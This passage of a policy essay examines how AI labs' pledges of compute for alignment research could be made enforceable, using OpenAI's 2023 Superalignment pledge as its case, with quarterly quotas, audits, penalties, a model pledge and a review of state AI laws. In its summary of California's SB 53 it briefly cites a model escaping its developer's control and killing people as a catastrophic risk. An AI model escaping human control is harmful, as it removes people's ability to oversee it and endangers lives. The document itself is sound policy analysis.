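| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Barely: the dates are private, but the prospectus mentions it | At least six weeks | No incident, by Amodei's account | Pretraining moved to January 2027 |

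## What would make a compute pledge harder to drop?

A compute pledge is harder to drop if outsiders can tell every quarter whether the company is keeping it, and if breaking it costs the company more than the GPUs would earn elsewhere. OpenAI's 2023 pledge met neither condition. New laws in California, New York and Illinois could help enforce a better pledge, but none requires a company to disclose how much compute it uses for safety.

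### Fixing the amount

OpenAI never published the total that its 20 percent was a share of. The remedy is to publish that total in chip-hours on the day of the pledge, with a rule for what it includes. The lab has to decide whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run its models, a question Epoch AI considers debatable. Anthropic pays for this capacity and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, until 2026, booked a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. "Twenty percent of our compute" could therefore mean different things at the two companies. A simple rule would count only the chips that the company itself can reassign.

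The pledge should also specify whether its percentage applies to all compute or only research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for serving its products, so a fifth of research compute would have been about a tenth of the total.

OpenAI also set a single deadline four years away, which left it free to supply almost all the compute at the end. A quarterly minimum would prevent that, and it suits a company that already budgets its GPUs by quarter. Outsiders could then spot a shortfall after three months.

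A company could still meet a pledge in GPU-hours with old hardware, since an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Converting the hours to H100-equivalents solves most of this problem, but large experiments may need the memory and fast connections of newer chips, so the pledge should also reserve some of the newest class. Dollars would be a worse unit. Epoch AI warns that spending on compute is not the same as computation performed, partly because research and training runs often differ in how efficiently they use their GPUs.

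Finally, the company has to define which research counts toward the pledge before it has a reason to broaden the definition. OpenAI did not describe its pledge as covering safety work across the company until after journalists had reported the team's compute shortage.

### Protecting the compute

The Superalignment team had to ask for GPUs from executives who were also allocating them to products and new models. A pledge would be harder to drop if the head of alignment research controlled the compute budget and only the board could overrule that person. A rule would then protect the team's compute, which had depended on Sutskever's personal influence. But the rule would be only as strong as the board, and most of OpenAI's board changed within days in November 2023.

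The company should also agree in advance to publish how much compute it supplies each quarter. Asking later worked badly in July 2024, when OpenAI answered a letter from U.S. senators without giving a figure.

A published figure needs an outside check, and Illinois has already written rules for one. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and sign the findings.

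An auditor could check a compute pledge in much the same way. Computing clusters normally record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, so counting the hours would be fairly easy. Judging whether the work counted toward the pledge would be harder and would probably require examining a sample of projects. None of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI has this job.

OpenAI's pledge also included no penalty for default. A cash payment is the obvious choice, but it deters less when compute becomes more valuable. Suppose a lab owes 10 million GPU-hours in a quarter and supplies only 2 million. If GPU-hours rent for $2 and the lab has promised to pay outside researchers one and a half times the rental price of any shortfall, it owes them $24 million. But if each hour is worth $5 to the lab in training its next model, the 8 million hours it withheld are worth $40 million, which is $16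 million more than the penalty.

If the lab instead has to repay 1.5 hours for each hour withheld, it owes 12 million hours, worth $60 million at the same hourly value. The lab then loses money by withholding the compute unless the value of an hour falls by more than a third before repayment is due.

A pledge also needs someone who can enforce it, and a lab could give that power to the employees who joined because of the pledge. OpenAI used its separation agreements to discourage former employees from speaking, but employment contracts could serve the opposite purpose. For example, if the team received less compute than promised for two quarters, the contracts could give alignment researchers the right to leave with all their equity and explain publicly why they left.

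### A model pledge

All of this fits in four sentences. The numbers are only examples.

> In every quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, we will make at least 10 percent of our research compute available for research on controlling AI systems more capable than any we have released. Monitoring products and training models for release do not count as such research. Research compute means every chip-hour that we control and do not use to serve customers, converted to H100-equivalents. At least half of the pledged compute will be on the newest class of chip we have in service. Our head of alignment will allocate the pledged compute, subject only to the board. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, we will publish our total research compute, the amount supplied under this pledge and an independent auditor's report. If we fall short, we will add one and a half times the shortfall to the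 next quarter's amount. After two short quarters in a row, we will not start a larger training run until we have supplied that extra compute.

A pledge of 10 percent of research compute sounds half as generous as OpenAI's 20 percent, but it would probably provide more compute because the amount grows with the company. If half of a lab's compute goes to research, the pledge is 5 percent of the total. In the earlier example, where capacity triples every year and supplies 40K over four years, that comes to 2K, compared with 0.8K under the best-supported reading of OpenAI's pledge.

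### How 2 percent becomes 20

The definition of qualifying research matters most, because a lab can change its reported share by changing the definition, without reallocating any GPUs. A hypothetical lab might use 100 million research GPU-hours in a quarter, equivalent to about 46,000 GPUs running continuously. Of those hours, it spends 12 million on monitoring its products, 6 million on training current models to behave and 2 million on research into controlling future systems. It could report a share of 20 percent if all three count, but only 2 percent if the definition is limited to research on future systems.

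The lab can report 20 percent if it counts everything related to safety, but it has to report 2 percent if it counts only the research on future systems, which uses about 900 GPUs. Both figures are accurate, but a researcher deciding whether to join the alignment team needs the 2 percent figure.

The broad figure can also rise while the research shrinks. Suppose monitoring grows to 18 million hours next quarter because more customers use the lab's products, while managers halve the research on future systems.

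| Use of research compute (million GPU-hours) | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring products | 12 | 18 |
| Training current models to behave | 6 | 6 |
| Research on future systems | 2 | 1 |
| Everything else | 80 | 75 |
| Share on the broad definition | 20% | 25% |
| Share on the narrow definition | 2% | 1% |

The lab could announce that its commitment to safety had grown by a quarter.

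It is also doubtful that monitoring belongs in a research budget. If the lab moved the 12 million monitoring hours to its product budget in the first quarter, 88 million research hours would remain. The broad share would fall from 20 to about 9 percent, and the narrow share would rise slightly to 2.3 percent.

Training current models is the hardest category to classify, because some of those 6 million hours may have been spent testing methods meant for stronger systems. One possible test is whether the lab would have done the work even without a model to release. People will disagree about particular projects, so the lab should publish the hours for each category as well as the percentage. Readers can then calculate the percentage using their own definition.

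### Objections to compute quotas

One objection to a quota is that it measures how much compute a lab uses for research rather than what the lab learns. It gives no credit for a method that saves compute, as CriticGPT did, and a team with hours to use up might run pointless experiments in the last week of the quarter. The best reply is to require the company to make the compute available without requiring the team to use it. The lab could publish the unused hours separately. Rewarding results instead would require a good measure of progress on aligning superintelligence, which nobody has. Still, a lab that supplies 10 percent of its compute isn't necessarily safer than one that supplies 5 percent.

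A fixed quarterly amount could also give a team too much compute early and too little later. Leike expected to need far more in the later years of his plan than at the start. The team should therefore be able to save part of its allowance. If it saves hours, they will become a smaller share of the lab's compute as the lab grows. For example, if a team saves 4 million of the lab's 100 million hours in a quarter and capacity triples within a year, those hours fall from 4 percent of a quarter's compute to 1.3 percent. If the team saves 4 percentage points instead, it gets 12 million hours. The lab would need a cap on savings, perhaps one year's allowance, or executives could press the team to keep postponing its share.

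Disclosure could help rivals too. A lab's quarterly compute total would show how fast it was growing and might hint at a large training run. But much of this information is already public. Epoch AI cites Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A lab that wanted to keep its total private could publish only the percentage and let the auditor confirm the total. Illinois lets a company restrict auditors' notes and require them to read sensitive material on its premises. Publishing only the percentage would work for the model pledge, which promises a share of current compute, but not for OpenAI's fixed amount, because a later percentage means little unless people know the original base.

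The most serious objection to binding pledges is that labs would refuse to sign them. OpenAI might never have announced 20 percent in 2023 if the promise had come with an auditor and a penalty, and other companies might decide it is safer to promise nothing. Some pledges probably would be lost this way. But a pledge the company has not budgeted for also does harm, because researchers choose jobs based on it. A binding promise of 5 percent of OpenAI's compute would have given the Superalignment team at least two and a half times what it reportedly received. A lab might also be more willing to sign if it could withdraw after, say, two quarters' notice and a published explanation. That would weaken the pledge but still give researchers some warning.

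### Deceptive statements

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. In its complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024), the privacy organisation EPIC asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI under that section. The agency has also sued over false promises about AI. In August 2025, the FTC (2025) accused the company Air AI of misleading small businesses with promises of large returns and guaranteed refunds, and alleged that some lost up to $250,000.

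The FTC would have a harder case over the compute pledge. Air AI's customers allegedly lost money because they believed its promises, while OpenAI made its pledge mainly to researchers and the public. The FTC would have to argue that the pledge mattered to people who used or paid for ChatGPT. It would also usually need evidence that OpenAI did not intend to keep the pledge or had no reasonable basis for making it, because a broken promise alone does not prove deception. OpenAI's 2024 statement that it "continue[s] to uphold" the commitment might be easier to test, because it describes what OpenAI was doing at the time. But the statement refers to AI safety in general, which makes it easier for OpenAI to defend.

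Florida has brought the closest thing to a test case. The state sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and mostly concerns harm to users. According to the website TokenFeed, the state also accuses OpenAI of giving only 1 to 2 percent of its computing resources to AI safety instead of the 20 percent it had signalled. TokenFeed wrote that OpenAI had not commented, though the company has said since 2024 that it is keeping the pledge.

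The state's figures match those in The New Yorker's profile of Altman from two months earlier, so they may not be new evidence. But if the case goes ahead, Florida could seek OpenAI's internal budgets, which would be much better evidence than anything now public. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* puts the potential fines at up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which would matter to OpenAI only if a court counted a very large number of violations.

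### The state laws on frontier AI

The new state laws offer a more direct way to enforce a pledge. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of compute. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control and killing more than 50 people. A lab that wrote a compute pledge into its framework would therefore have a legal duty to keep it. The law did not exist when OpenAI made its pledge in 2023.

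But the lab could later remove the pledge, as long as it disclosed the change. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company is following its framework. A false claim today about alignment compute might break this rule even if the framework did not mention compute. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a vague definition of safety would make this exemption easier to claim.

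The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adds the annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws. The Illinois bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because leading developers operate in all three states.

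| Law | Duty to follow published framework begins | Maximum penalty | Annual outside audit | Must disclose safety compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes | No |

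These penalties are too small to protect a large compute pledge. The hypothetical lab that withheld 8 million GPU-hours kept compute worth $16 million at rental prices, but a first violation would cost it at most $1 million. Lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The laws would also have done little for the people who exposed OpenAI's shortfall. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Some alignment researchers might not qualify, and these provisions don't cover leaks to journalists, which is how the public learned about Superalignment's compute. The Illinois audits also come too late for the 2023 pledge, since they begin about six months after its four years end.

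New York may have the easiest route to mandatory disclosure. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider extra reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to make AI companies report how much compute they use for safety research, without needing a new law. Companies might object that this goes beyond the act, because the act's examples are about incidents and safety frameworks, not research budgets.

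### Other labs' figures

No frontier lab appears to publish the share of its compute that it uses for safety, and OpenAI has published only its pledge. Outsiders know more about other parts of AI companies' budgets. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but it has no category for safety and can't separate Anthropic's staff costs.

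Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The comparable shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The other $4.5 billion covered all of OpenAI's other experiments, including an unspecified amount for alignment research.

Counting publications doesn't show how many GPUs each project used. It also doesn't capture unpublished work. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an online discussion of estimates based on published work, includes an objection that frontier labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models. Safety therefore makes up a larger share of the research labs publish than of the research they do.
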